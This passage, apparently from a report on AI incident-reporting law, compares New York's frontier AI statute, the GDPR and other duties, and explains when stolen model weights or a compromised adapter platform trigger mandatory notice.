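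New York's reporting deadline may run from the moment a developer determines that an incident has occurred, in which case a slow investigation would postpone it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports this starting point but was written before the final text. Accounts differ on who must comply. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a law for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, while Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) describes two tiers in the final version, with the heaviest duties for "large frontier developers". A smaller developer of a frontier model should therefore not assume that it is exempt.

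Most companies that tune a model for their own use are far below these computing thresholds. If a stranger copies their weights and no personal data is involved, none of the four rules requires a report. Nor do the rules require one for an altered model that harms nobody or, generally, for an open registry that no one is known to have entered. In the invented incident, only the GDPR would apply, and only because the two compromised servers handled people's requests.

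Other duties may still apply. The Coalition for Secure AI points to separate EU rules for critical infrastructure and for financial institutions, and to breach laws in all 50 US states. Contracts also matter, especially for a platform that stores its customers' adapters. Unless the contract requires notice, a customer may learn that their adapter was stolen only if the platform chooses to tell them.
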